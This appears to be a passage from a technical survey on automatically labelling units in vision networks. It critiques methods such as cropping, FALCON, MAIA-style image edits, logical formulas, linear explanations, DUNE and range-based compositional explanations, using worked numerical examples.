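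The check is also poor at catching this error, because it compares samples that activate the unit with random ones that presumably don't. In the boat example, only 155 of the 950 inactive images (16%) contain water. With ten active and ten random inactive images, "water" would on average fit nine of the active images and 1.6 of the inactive ones, for an F1-score of about 0.87. Over all 1,000 images, its F1-score is 0.36. A label that names the surroundings can therefore score higher on such a check than the 0.8 that Naghashyar and colleagues report for "facing direction relations".

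### Cropping to the active region

Cropping goes one step further than an overlay by removing what lies outside the active region. Bai and colleagues crop automatically. For each activation map, they choose the threshold that best separates high values (foreground) from low ones, using a standard method that maximises

$$\sigma_B^2 = W_b W_f (\mu_b - \mu_f)^2$$

where $W_b$ and $W_f$ are the shares of background and foreground pixels and $\mu_b$ and $\mu_f$ are their average activations. The program draws a rectangle around each region above the threshold and cuts out the largest ones, skipping any that overlap too much with an earlier crop. (Bai and colleagues give the overlap limit as an IoU of 4. An IoU can't exceed 1, so they may mean 0.4. Taken literally, the limit would never exclude anything.)

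The program then adds the crops to the original probe images and selects the top-activating images from the combined set, ranked by average activation over the picture. This ranking favours crops. If a boat fills a tenth of a picture, with an activation of 10 on the boat and 0 elsewhere, the average is 1. If the network responds the same way to a crop that the boat nearly fills, the average is close to 10.

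Running the crops through the network is also a small causal test. If a crop still activates the unit strongly, nothing outside the rectangle was necessary. The test can't rule out the influence of surroundings inside the rectangle, though, and a rectangle around a boat will usually include some water.

Bai and colleagues support cropping with examples in which it removes irrelevant features from the labels. They don't count how often it helps or harms in this way, though such counts would be useful because they also show that using crops alone can cause the kind of error cropping is supposed to prevent. Neuron 120 in Layer 3 was active on very small regions, and the crops gave the captioning model so little information that it was liable to name things unrelated to the unit. Two whole pictures among the top-activating images made the concept, "canine", much clearer.

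Bai and colleagues cite Neuron 64 in Layer 1, the "blue" or "aquatic" unit, as another example of the drawbacks of cropping. But the crops may have removed the surroundings, and the whole pictures may have restored them.

Cropping also can't separate things that occupy the same pixels. If Neuron 1880 responds to lines and the lines are branches, every crop that shows the lines also shows the branches. The same is true of a colour and the object that has it, or an animal's pose and its body.

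### Comparing with similar pictures that leave the unit inactive

*Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) presents FALCON, a method that crops the images that activate a unit most and uses CLIP to match the crops with captions from LAION-400m, a very large collection of captioned pictures. FALCON scores and ranks the words in these captions, then uses images that activate the unit only weakly to eliminate concepts that are probably spurious. For the boat unit, the captions might suggest "boat", "sail" and "sea". If the weakly activating images include open sea, the method drops "sea".

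How well this works depends on which weakly activating images the program uses, and descriptions of the method differ on this. *CoSy* (2024), a study of how to evaluate unit labels, describes FALCON as collecting the least activating images. Bai and colleagues describe it as looking for images that resemble the top-activating ones but activate the unit weakly. Kalibhat and colleagues themselves call the images "counterfactual", which fits the second description better. The difference matters a great deal for this error because the least activating images for a boat unit may well be kitchens and dogs, and eliminating "kitchen" still leaves "sea" as a possible label. Images that look like boats at sea but leave the unit inactive will mostly be pictures of the sea, so the program can use them to eliminate "sea".

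Even with well-chosen images, elimination can remove correct words when a unit responds to a combination. A boat-on-water unit, for example, is inactive for both open sea and boats on trailers. If the comparison images include both, the method will eliminate "sea" and "boat", although the correct label needs both words. Elimination can also wrongly remove "boat" for a unit that responds to boats in general, because CLIP may match the word to an image where the boat is too small to activate the unit.

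Like the scores in the worked example, the comparison needs suitable probe images. If every picture of the sea has a boat in it, there are no pictures of the sea without a boat to compare with. According to *CoSy*, the original version of FALCON covers only units that meet its criteria for being explainable, which include having more than ten highly activating images, and on ResNet-18 it could be applied only to Layers 2 to 4. Bai and colleagues add that FALCON misses concepts that involve the whole picture because it relies on crops, a limitation that they say Kalibhat and colleagues also noted. They also point out that it outputs single words or sets of words instead of phrases.

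### Editing the picture

If the probe images contain no boats on land and no empty sea, a program can try to make such pictures. Describe-and-Dissect generates images from scratch when it chooses among its candidate labels, but this only partly solves the problem, because an image generator given the prompt "a boat" will probably put the boat on water. Editing an existing picture of a boat at sea gives more control. One edit replaces the water with a car park, another removes the boat, and each should leave the rest of the picture unchanged.

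Removing the boat from an image and replacing the water are both necessary to tell whether a unit responds to boats, to water, or only to boats on water. If the activation falls only when the boat is removed, that indicates a response to boats, and if it falls only when the water is replaced, that indicates a response to water. If it falls in both cases, the unit responds only to boats on water. A fall after one edit can't distinguish this last case from a response to the boat or water alone.

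Real activations seldom go neatly to zero, so it helps to add a picture with neither boat nor water and compute what statisticians call the interaction:

$$I = a(\text{boat, sea}) - a(\text{boat, land}) - a(\text{no boat, sea}) + a(\text{no boat, land})$$

In an invented example, a unit's activation is 10 for a boat on the sea, 6 for the boat alone, 1 for the sea alone and 0 for neither. The remaining 3 is the interaction, which appears only when the boat and the sea are together. A fair label would be "boats, especially on water".

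MAIA's bow-tie edits are experiments of this kind, and later systems can run them too. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) presents SAIA, which reuses most of MAIA's interface to find out which visual attributes a network relies on. Its toolkit includes image editing specifically to create "controlled counterfactuals", and it can also describe the regions where a unit was active. SAIA can refer back to the results of earlier experiments in its code, which makes it easier to compare several edits.

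MAIA's editing tool sometimes left the intended object in place. In the boat example, if part of the boat remains, the unit stays active on a picture that the agent treats as showing only the sea, and the result looks like causal evidence for "water". Edits can also change too much. A tool that replaces the sea with a car park may redraw the hull, change the light or shrink the boat, and any of these could lower the activation. Checking each edited picture before using it would catch the worst failures, as would repeating the edit on many pictures. But the instructions that *AnyBottle* gives its MAIA-style agent recommend small experiments, with one to three prompts or edits at a time. Such experiments give quick feedback, but they are weak support for a causal claim unless the agent repeats them.

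### How much the replacement matters

Batra and colleagues published some of the few measurements of how units respond when part of the input is replaced, although they replaced the whole picture and not just its background. Their units were sparse-autoencoder features in PaliGemma 2, a Google model that answers questions about pictures, selected for links to spatial relations, unsafe requests or text in pictures. They kept the question fixed and replaced the picture with another from the same test set, a plain grey rectangle, or random noise. The table shows how much the units' average activation changed, with 300 samples per unit.

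| Units linked to | Another picture | Grey rectangle | Random noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial relations | −7.2% | −8.3% | −13.2% |
| Unsafe requests | −4.2% | −21.8% | −8.6% |
| Text in pictures | −16.6% | −36.8% | −28.7% |

The size of the effect depends on the replacement. For the units linked to unsafe requests, a grey rectangle lowered the activation five times as much as another picture from the same set did. Batra and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the fact that another picture will often contain some of what the unit responds to. Background edits have the same problem. If a lake replaces the sea behind a boat, the boat is still on water. A boat on a grey rectangle is unlike anything the network normally receives, so the activation might fall because the picture is strange. It would be wise to try several backgrounds and distrust any result that holds for only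 one.

Every replacement lowered the activation in every group, which partly supports Batra and colleagues' conclusion that the units are image-grounded. But the units linked to spatial relations kept more than 90% of their average activation when a grey rectangle replaced the picture. Some of this remaining activation may be a constant level unrelated to the input, but much of it could come from the question. If so, the question triggers these units and the picture is part of the surroundings, so a label that describes what the pictures show is at best incomplete.

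The researchers tried to exclude units of this kind by replacing the questions in each unit's top-activating samples with neutral prompts and keeping only the units that stayed active. About 60% of the candidates for spatial relations passed, so activation in the other 40% or so had depended on the original wording. The filter is fairly lenient, because a unit had to stay active on only one of five prompts. The prompts for spatial units also still mention spatial arrangement, though they avoid words such as "left" and "above". One is "Explain the relative positioning of objects without naming directions." A unit that responds to questions about position, regardless of what the picture shows, could therefore pass.

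### The cost of finding out

Causal experiments cost more than other ways of checking a label. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) ran MAIA with GPT-4o, which is newer and cheaper than the original GPT-4V, on 100 random units from each of two networks. This cost about $65 for units in the last block of ResNet-50 and $116 for units in a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. These sums include retrying about 10 and 20 units, respectively, that got no description the first time. At the ResNet-50 rate, all 2,048 units in that block would cost about $1,300. *AnyBottle* has a shortened MAIA prompt for models that run locally, so the price may be coming down, though a smaller model could also be worse at designing experiments.

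For most units, starting with the probe images makes sense because finding pictures of water without boats and reading off the activations takes almost no effort. In the worked example, those 155 pictures are enough to reject "water", and the five pictures of dry docks support "boat" over "boat on water". Editing images is worthwhile when the probe set has too few pictures that show the trigger or its surroundings alone, or when the two occupy the same pixels, as with lines in branches.

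## Single labels for units that respond to several things

A *polysemantic* unit responds to two or more unrelated things. Olah, Schubert, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, described the best-known example, a unit in Google's early image classifier InceptionV1 that activates on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. According to AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, nobody has found a feature shared by cats and cars that would explain this. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an earlier report of such units, from 2016. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, repeat the usual explanation that a layer represents more concepts than it has units, so some concepts have to share units.

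A program that must give one label to a unit that responds to several things may name one trigger and drop the rest, or choose a category broad enough to cover them all. Suppose 100 of 1,000 probe images activate a unit, 60 with cat faces and 40 with car fronts, and no other images show either. The label "cat faces" would leave out the 40 car images. The label "animals or vehicles" would cover all 100, but if 500 of the probe images show an animal or vehicle, it would also cover 400 that don't activate the unit.

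| Label | Images that fit | Active images that fit | Recall | Precision | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat face | 60 | 60 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| animals and vehicles | 500 | 100 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| cat face OR car front | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a unit that responds to cat faces and cars, the label "cat face" is too specific and "animals and vehicles" is too general. The usual repair, making the label broader or narrower, doesn't work here. Widening "cat face" to "cat" and then to "animal" adds more and more images that leave the unit inactive, but no cars. A category broad enough to include cars also includes 400 of these inactive images.

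A program's settings partly determine which mistake it makes. In CLIP-Dissect and MILAN, the choice depends on $\lambda$, the weight of the penalty for labels that fit many images. If the probabilities in their score are shares of images, "animals and vehicles" scores higher than "cat face" when $\lambda$ is below 0.24, and lower when it is above. Raising $\lambda$ past that point to avoid vague labels therefore makes the program leave out the cars. The generated pictures in Describe-and-Dissect should have a similar effect, since most pictures of "animals and vehicles" would contain neither a cat's face nor the front of a car.

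The instructions to the describing model can also rule out the correct answer. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o describe units in LLaVA 1.5, an openly released model that answers questions about pictures. They told GPT-4o that each neuron looks for "some particular thing" and asked for a summary "in a single sentence", without a list of example words. These instructions are reasonable for most units, but a correct description of the InceptionV1 unit would have to list the several things it responds to.

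### When two triggers count as one

Xu and colleagues examined the 50 samples that most activated each of several units. They judged that one unit represented only lamps, and that another was polysemantic because it responded strongly to both doughnuts and carrots. A third responded to airplanes and airports. They classified it as having a single concept, but conceded that airplanes and airports could equally be counted as two concepts or as one called "aviation".

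Doughnuts and carrots also have a common name, since both are food. But that label fits the unit only if other foods activate it too. The pictures came from COCO, where people have also marked pizza, broccoli and bananas, so this would be easy to check. If pizza and broccoli don't activate the unit, "food" is the same kind of mistake as "animals and vehicles". The 50 strongest samples aren't enough for this check, because a pizza that doesn't activate the unit will never be among them.

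Whether "airplane OR airport" counts as one concept or two matters for claims about how common polysemantic units are and for methods that must decide how many labels to write. It does not matter for judging the label, which makes the same predictions either way.

Bağcı and colleagues use a criterion that doesn't depend on vocabulary. They assume that unrelated triggers activate a unit through different units in the previous layer. If fur detectors activate the InceptionV1 unit in one picture and headlight detectors activate it in another, the unit has two triggers. This is sensible, but it may divide things that people regard as one. For example, a dog seen from the front and a dog seen from the side could easily activate a unit through different units in the previous layer.

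### Logical formulas

The oldest correction, from *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020), replaces the single word with a formula that joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT. As *CoSy* explains, the method keeps Network Dissection's images with marked regions and its IoU score, so it mostly suits convolutional channels.

The program uses beam search. It first scores each concept on its own and keeps the best few. It then joins each of these to every concept in the vocabulary, scores the resulting formulas, and again keeps the best few. It repeats this step until the formulas reach a preset length. In the invented example, the first round would find "cat face", with an IoU of 0.6, and the second "cat face OR car front", with an IoU of 1.

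Formulas can also show that a label was too narrow. One unit looked like a bullring detector, but its formula showed that it detected fields in general. Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 random units and their length-10 formulas by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and 31% were polysemantic. With 128 units, the margin of error is about eight percentage points.

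The rise in IoU as formulas get longer is weaker evidence than it looks. The best possible score can never fall when longer formulas are allowed, since the shorter ones are still available, and it is easy to make it rise. Let $I$ be the number of images that both activate the unit and fit the formula, and $U$ the number that do either. Adding another concept with OR brings in $h$ more active images and $m$ inactive ones. The IoU then improves whenever

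$$\frac{I+h}{U+m} > \frac{I}{U}, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad \frac{h}{m} > \frac{I}{U}.$$

Adding a concept to a label raises the IoU whenever the ratio of active to inactive images it brings in is higher than the current IoU, which can be very low. Suppose $I$ is 5 and $U$ is 100, for an IoU of 0.05, which is above the 0.04 threshold in Network Dissection. Adding "OR lamp" brings in two active images and 30 inactive ones. The IoU rises to 7/130, or 0.054, even though the addition is wrong for those 30 images.

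The program also chooses each addition from a long vocabulary, so it will add some concepts by luck. Scoring the finished formula on new images would expose these. It wouldn't expose "lamp" if the weak association is real, for instance because lamps tend to appear in the same rooms as whatever the unit responds to. A fairer test of the gain would be to run the same search on a unit whose activations have been shuffled among the images, to see how much the IoU rises by chance.

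Mu and Andreas report that gains shrink after length 10, and they connect this with an earlier finding that few units detect more than ten concepts. But gains would shrink for almost any unit, because the search makes the best additions first and each success makes the next improvement harder. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey that covers the language-model half of their work, also criticizes them for not validating the rules separately.

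The 31% figure is hard to interpret. Some of the unrelated concepts in a ten-term formula may be lamps of the kind just described, which would make the figure too high. But the formulas describe only a unit's highest activations, and including weaker ones could reveal further triggers.

Beam search can also miss the best formula. Hernandez and colleagues' unit that activates on grass near animals needs "grass AND animal", but if neither word is among the best few on its own, the program never tries them together. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) guarantees the best formula only among those the beam can reach. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) removes this restriction by breaking the IoU into parts whose limits can be calculated, so the program can safely discard whole groups of formulas without scoring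 each one. It still selects the formula with the highest IoU, so it will still produce errors such as "OR lamp", which come from the score.

### Weighted sums

"Cat face OR car front" treats both triggers alike, although the unit may respond more strongly to one. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), by Oikarinen and Weng, gives each concept a weight instead. The explanation predicts the activation for an image $x$ as

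$$\hat{a}(x) = \sum_k w_k\, c_k(x),$$

where $c_k(x)$ is the degree to which concept $k$ is present and $w_k$ is its weight. An explanation such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat" predicts an activation of 3 for a dog, 2 for a cat and 5 for a picture with both. Oikarinen and Weng describe this as the inverse of a linear probe, a common tool that predicts a concept from activations. They keep the sum short so that people can read it, and test it by comparing its predictions with the unit's real activations.

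In the invented example, suppose the unit's activation is 3 on every cat face, 2 on every car front and 0 elsewhere.

| Explanation | Correlation with the activations |
| --- | --- |
| animals and vehicles | 0.33 |
| cat face | 0.87 |
| cat face OR car front | 0.98 |
| 3 × cat face + 2 × car front | 1 |

Most of the improvement over "cat face" comes from mentioning the cars, and the weights add little. They would matter more if the two triggers differed more in strength. The table also shows that a description can have a high correlation even when it omits a trigger. "Cat face" gets 0.87 while leaving out 40% of the images that activate the unit.

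A sum can't express a combination unless the vocabulary already contains it. In the earlier example of a unit with an activation of 10 for a boat at sea, 6 for a boat alone and 1 for the sea alone, "6 × boat + 1 × sea" predicts only 7 for the boat at sea, because it leaves out the interaction, which adds 3. A formula can include "boat AND sea" but, unlike a sum, can't give a term a strength. Extra terms can make a sum look more accurate than it is, as they can with a formula, because adding a concept never worsens the best fit to the images used for fitting. The number of terms in a sum therefore doesn't show how many things trigger the unit.

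### Several labels for one unit

A program can also write more than one label for a unit. Bai and colleagues changed Describe-and-Dissect so that it keeps several of its best candidate labels instead of only the best one. If labels have a CLIP similarity above 0.81, the program keeps only the top ones and drops the others as repeats.

The modified method's label for Neuron 508 in Layer 2 of ResNet-50 listed polka dots and metal textures, and described the textures as mainly black and white. Its label for Neuron 511 in Layer 3 listed interior elements, again mostly black and white. These labels are more informative than one phrase would be, but "black and white" seems to describe the same pictures as the other terms, not a separate trigger. Readers can't tell from a bare list whether the unit needs all the listed properties together (AND) or responds to any one of them (OR).

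The cut-off of 0.81 looks too high to separate real differences from differences in wording. In Bai and colleagues' own comparison, two people's descriptions of the same unit had an average CLIP similarity of 0.788. A typical pair of this kind would fall below the cut-off and count as two distinct labels. (Those descriptions were noisy, and some may really have been about different things.)

A more serious problem is that the extra labels come from the same five candidates as before, and GPT-3.5 was told to make those cover most of the captions. If twelve of fifteen captions describe cats and three describe cars, that instruction makes a candidate that mentions cars less likely, and keeping more candidates doesn't help. Grouping the pictures first and captioning each group separately should work better. Bai and colleagues give examples of the additional labels but do not count how often they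 are right, and they say that polysemantic units remain a problem for their method and its rivals. PRISM, a framework published in 2025, also gives a unit several descriptions, but it describes units in language models.

### Splitting the unit

DUNE changes the network by replacing a polysemantic unit with several *subunits* that add up to the original. A labelling program can then label each subunit separately. Sparse autoencoders are used for a similar purpose on a whole layer at once, but they reproduce the layer only approximately, which can make the network less accurate.

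The method first collects the places in the probe images where the unit's activation is highest. In the main experiment these are 400,000 image patches, roughly one in six of those recorded, so they include far more than the usual top fifteen. For each patch, the program calculates how much every unit in the preceding layer contributed. This is exact, because before any final non-linear step the unit's activation is a weighted sum of its inputs:

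$$a = \sum_j W_j q_j + b$$

Here $q_j$ is the activation of input $j$, $W_j$ is its weight, and $b$ is a constant, so input $j$ contributes $W_j q_j$. The program then groups patches with similar patterns of contributions. Each group stands for one trigger and gets one subunit. If an input clearly contributes more to one group than to the others, that group's subunit receives the input's whole weight. If several groups stand out together, their subunits share the weight. If no group stands out, all the subunits get equal parts.

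An invented version of the InceptionV1 unit with three inputs and no constant shows how this works.

| Input | Original weight | Contribution, cat picture | Contribution, car picture | Weight in cat subunit | Weight in car subunit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fur | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| headlights | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| curved edges | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The original unit's activation is 8 on the cat and 7 on the car. The cat subunit's activation is 7 on the cat and 1 on the car, and the car subunit's is 1 on the cat and 6 on the car. The subunits' activations add up to the original on any picture, because each weight has only been divided between them. The separation isn't perfect, since the cat subunit still responds slightly to cars through the curved edges that cats and cars share.

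Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE on the last layer of DINOv2-B, a vision model from Meta, with about eight subunits per original unit. Coherence is the average similarity, in the network's own representation, of the 100 images that most activate a unit. Prediction is the correlation between real activations and those predicted from a single concept, measured on images not used to choose the concept. The two sparse autoencoders are the strongest of several they tested.

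| Method | Coherence | Prediction | Classification accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original units | 0.36 | 0.10 | 84.3% |
| Archetypal sparse autoencoder | 0.52 | 0.33 | 81.3% |
| Matching-pursuit sparse autoencoder | 0.57 | 0.32 | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 0.65 | 0.34 | 84.3% |

Splitting the weights at random into the same number of subunits gave scores of 0.36 for coherence and 0.13 for prediction. The improvement therefore comes from how DUNE divides the weights, not from the larger number of units. When three AI models compared sets of nine top-activating images, they chose DUNE's in 67% of comparisons and the original units' in 43%. They chose one competing method's sets more often, in 78% of comparisons, but that method reduced accuracy to 78.3%.

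The results on other networks are more mixed. DUNE had the highest coherence on all five networks in the next table, but the best sparse autoencoder beat it on three of them at prediction, which matters more for labels.

| Network | Original units | Best sparse autoencoder | DUNE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2-B | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| DINOv2-L, a larger version | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet-21k | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
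| SigLIP2-B | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| ConvNeXtV2-Base | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

The difference on ViT-B/16 is well within the variation between runs. On ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional network, DUNE barely improved on the original units (from 0.182 to 0.185), although coherence rose from 0.10 to 0.33. The top images for each subunit became more alike, but a single concept was hardly better at predicting the activations than before. In every network, DUNE keeps the output exactly the same.

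Bağcı and colleagues also used the subunits to change what a model says about a picture. They asked LLaVA-OneVision, another model that answers questions about pictures, whether a certain object was present, then set to zero the subunits that pushed it towards "yes". In the best setting, this removed the object from 69% of the captions and kept 56% of the other objects mentioned. The best sparse autoencoder removed the object from 53% of captions and kept 60% of the others. The subunits' effect on the captions is causal evidence that they correspond to something the model uses, but losing 44% of the other objects suggests that many subunits are still mixed.

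The number of triggers found for a unit depends partly on the researchers' choices. The grouping algorithm determines the number of groups for each unit, and the published examples for DINOv2-B range from one to eight. But Bağcı and colleagues adjusted its settings to reach a chosen average, so that they could compare DUNE with sparse autoencoders of the same size. On DINOv2-B, the prediction score rose from 0.29 with about four subunits per unit to 0.34 with eight and 0.36 with sixteen. As with the length of formulas, a better score doesn't show that the extra subunits are separate triggers, since dividing a dog unit by breed would also make each subunit's top images more alike.

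In one run with an average of about four, DUNE split 673 of the layer's 768 units (88%). Mu and Andreas called 31% of their units polysemantic. The networks and activation ranges differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the definition. Mu and Andreas counted a unit as polysemantic only if a person found its concepts unrelated, while DUNE splits a unit whenever its inputs form distinct groups.

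DUNE doesn't write labels, and Bağcı and colleagues named the subunits in their examples by hand. A program that labelled every subunit would produce about eight times as many labels as before, with some repeats, because subunits of different units can respond to the same thing. The list of labels for one unit would have a clear meaning, because the subunits' activations add up to the unit's. Each label would still be a rough guide, though. Even on DINOv2-B, the average correlation is 0.34, so a single concept accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in a typical subunit's activation.

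## Labels that describe only the strongest responses

A program that labels a unit from its top-activating images can miss a second trigger that produces weaker responses. The InceptionV1 unit responds strongly to both cat faces and car fronts, so anyone who studies its top-activating images can list both. But suppose a unit responds strongly to skiing and more weakly to dogs. Its top-activating images show only skiing, and the label "skiing" fits them all. A longer formula or a second label won't help if the program derives it from the same images.

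A label *describes only the strongest responses* if its recall is high in the top activation range and much lower in the ranges below. In an invented example, 400 of 1,000 probe images activate a unit to some degree. Skiing appears in 25 images, all among the 400.

| Activation range | Images | Images that show skiing | Recall in this range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| above 8 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 to 8 | 90 | 9 | 0.10 |
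| 0 to 2 | 300 | 6 | 0.02 |
| All active images | 400 | 25 | 0.06 |

Over all active images, "skiing" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.06, so it is far too specific. If the program counts the unit as active only above 8, recall rises to 1 and precision falls to 10/25, or 0.4. The label then looks too general, because 15 of the 25 skiing pictures fall below the threshold.

Low recall in the weaker ranges doesn't prove that the label needs an addition. The 81 middle-range images without skiing might show dogs, which would be a second trigger, or snowy slopes, which would mean "skiing" is too narrow. They might also have nothing in common.

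### How little of the activation range most methods use

MILAN labels a unit from its top 15 images, or 0.03% of ImageNet's 50,000-image validation set. CLIP-Dissect can score words against the whole probe set, but Oikarinen and Weng use only the top 100 images, or 0.2% of that set. They give the top image a weight of 0.998, the hundredth 0.97, and the rest zero. Network Dissection keeps only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations, so if a unit has a non-zero activation at 30% of locations, the method leaves out 59 of every 60 such locations.

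Cosine similarity worked badly, which is a practical reason to use the cut-offs. But for a simpler variant of their score, Oikarinen and Weng chose a cut-off of 28 images because it worked best on units in the final layer of ResNet-50. Each of those units represents one class, and the validation set has only 50 images of each class. A cut-off that suits such narrow units may work poorly for a unit that responds to something more common.

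Oikarinen and Weng also tested whether their labels fit images that activate a unit less strongly. They took the most interpretable units, according to CLIP-Dissect, in a ResNet-18 trained on scenes and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and randomly sampled images from each unit's top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of activations. The labels matched the top 0.1% quite well, but many images in the top 1% and 5% were only slightly related to the label. Labels for colours and other simple concepts fit these images better than labels for complex concepts.

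They acknowledge that some of this drift is expected, because the probe set has few images of each complex concept. In ImageNet's validation set, a unit that responded perfectly to one class would have that class's 50 images as its top 0.1%. Those images would make up only 10% of the top 1% and 2% of the top 5%, so a random sample of ten from the top 5% would have an 82% chance of including none of them. The label would seem to fail even though it was correct. A colour can appear in thousands of images, so examples of it don't run out as quickly.

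The activation values would help separate the two explanations. If the unrelated images in the top 5% barely activate the unit, the program has run out of examples. If they activate it half as strongly as the highest-ranked images do, the label leaves out something substantial. Oikarinen and Weng judged the images by eye and gave no counts, so their check is a good reason to look at weaker responses but doesn't show how common the error is.

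### A formula for each activation range

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, by La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, presents a method that labels the weaker responses separately. It collects a unit's non-zero activations at all locations in all probe images and uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide them by value into five groups. The lowest and highest values in each group define an activation range. For each range, the method marks the locations whose activations fall inside it and searches for the formula of up to three concepts that has the highest IoU with them. Each unit therefore gets five formulas instead of one.

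Mu and Andreas's search for logical formulas took more than an hour per unit for the top 0.5% of activations alone. La Rosa and colleagues cut this to under two minutes by first calculating the highest IoU each formula could have. For "A OR B", the label's overlap with the active locations can't exceed the sum of the overlaps for A and B, and its area can't be smaller than the larger of A and B. The program skips any formula whose highest possible IoU is below one it has already found. On average, it fully scored about 130 formulas per unit, down from about 40,000.

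K-means was chosen over fixed percentiles so that each range would collect activations with a shared meaning. However, k-means uses only the activation values, not the pictures, so it may still split one concept across ranges or put two in the same range. With 10 or 15 ranges, fewer than 30% of the labels were new, and the rest were repeats.

The main results are for the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. Recall and precision are shares of pixels. Concept coverage is the share of images containing the labelled concept in which the concept overlaps with activations in the range. Range coverage is the share of images with activations in the range in which those activations overlap with the labelled concept. (The researchers call these sample coverage and explanation coverage.) The last column shows how similar the unit's activations remained when the researchers hid everything in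 the image except the labelled region, with 1 meaning the same pattern.

| Labels | IoU | Recall | Precision | Concept coverage | Range coverage | Similarity after masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network Dissection | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Formula for the top 0.5% | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Five ranges, average | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
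| Range 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Range 2 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Range 3 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Range 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Range 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.58 |

On average, the new method scores better than both older methods on every measure except the masking test. But La Rosa and colleagues point out that ranges 1 and 2 lift the average. Without them, the average IoU is 0.10, precision is slightly lower than for the single formula, and concept coverage is about the same. Recall (0.27) and range coverage (0.37) are still clearly higher. Part of that advantage may come from the width of the ranges, since activations that fill more of each picture will overlap with almost any label more often.

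### What the untrained networks revealed

The almost perfect coverage in the weakest ranges made La Rosa and colleagues suspicious. When they read the labels, they found many that joined colours, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", or combined colours with a very general concept, such as "Black OR Blue OR Sky". The same few labels appeared for many units.

They then ran the method on untrained networks, and every range received labels of this kind. The researchers call these *default labels*, meaning the labels the search returns when activations are random.

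This behaviour follows from the definition of IoU. Suppose a range covers a share $p$ of all locations, scattered at random, and a label covers a share $s$. The expected overlap is $ps$, so

$$\text{IoU} \approx \frac{ps}{p+s-ps}.$$

For any fixed $p$, the IoU expected by chance rises with $s$. The search therefore picks the label that covers the most area, and a union of common colours covers a lot of it. If the range covers a third of all locations and the label covers half, the IoU expected by chance is 0.25. The same label would get only 0.005 by chance against the top 0.5% of locations. An IoU of 0.27 for a wide range can therefore indicate a weaker match than 0.08 for a narrow one, so averaging the two makes little sense.

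Default labels are associated with activations near zero. The table gives the share of 128 random units with a default label in each range. The ResNet-18 layer replaces all negative activations with zero, so its weakest range is the one closest to zero. The DenseNet161 layer keeps negative activations, so activations near zero fall in the middle.

| Network | Range 1 | Range 2 | Range 3 | Range 4 | Range 5 |
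| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 93% | 37% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| DenseNet161 | 5% | 60% | 95% | 30% | 5% |

Many labelling methods would benefit from a control like this, but a default label doesn't prove that a range is meaningless. If a range covers a third of all locations and dogs cover 1%, "dog" can't have an IoU above 0.03, even if every dog in the probe images falls inside the range. A default label with an IoU of 0.25 will always score higher. The method could therefore overlook a weak but consistent response to dogs.

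The control also casts doubt on an earlier experiment in the same paper. La Rosa and colleagues labelled 100 units while lowering the threshold from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 50%. Colour labels became more common and object labels less so, which they took as a sign that units respond to different things at different activation levels. They rejected the simpler explanation that a wider range favours larger concepts, because colours and objects have similar average areas. But a wider range would also favour more frequent concepts by chance alone, and La Rosa notes in his doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), that colours are the most frequent concepts in the annotations.

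### What the weaker responses contain

Many labels look meaningful in activation ranges above those near zero. La Rosa and colleagues give unit 455 in ResNet-18 as an example of a unit whose labels remain related, since it responds to streets in more specific settings as activation rises. Unit 368 has labels as different as windmill, closet and amusement park across its ranges. A label based only on the top range would be somewhat too narrow for unit 455 and would omit most of what the method found for unit 368.

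In layers without negative activations, the researchers also saw a general pattern they call *progressive specialisation*. Weaker activations tended to go with general concepts such as "building" or "sky", and stronger ones with more specific objects. The weaker activations were often around the object that caused the strongest ones.

That location suggests that the pattern may simply come from enlarging the activation map. A late layer's map is a coarse grid, which the program enlarges to the size of the picture. If the program blends neighbouring values when it does this, every peak gets a rim of middling values. A unit that responds only to windmills would then have middling activations on the sky around them, and the method could label that range "sky", repeating the surroundings error. Labelling the ranges on the original grid would show how much of the pattern remains.

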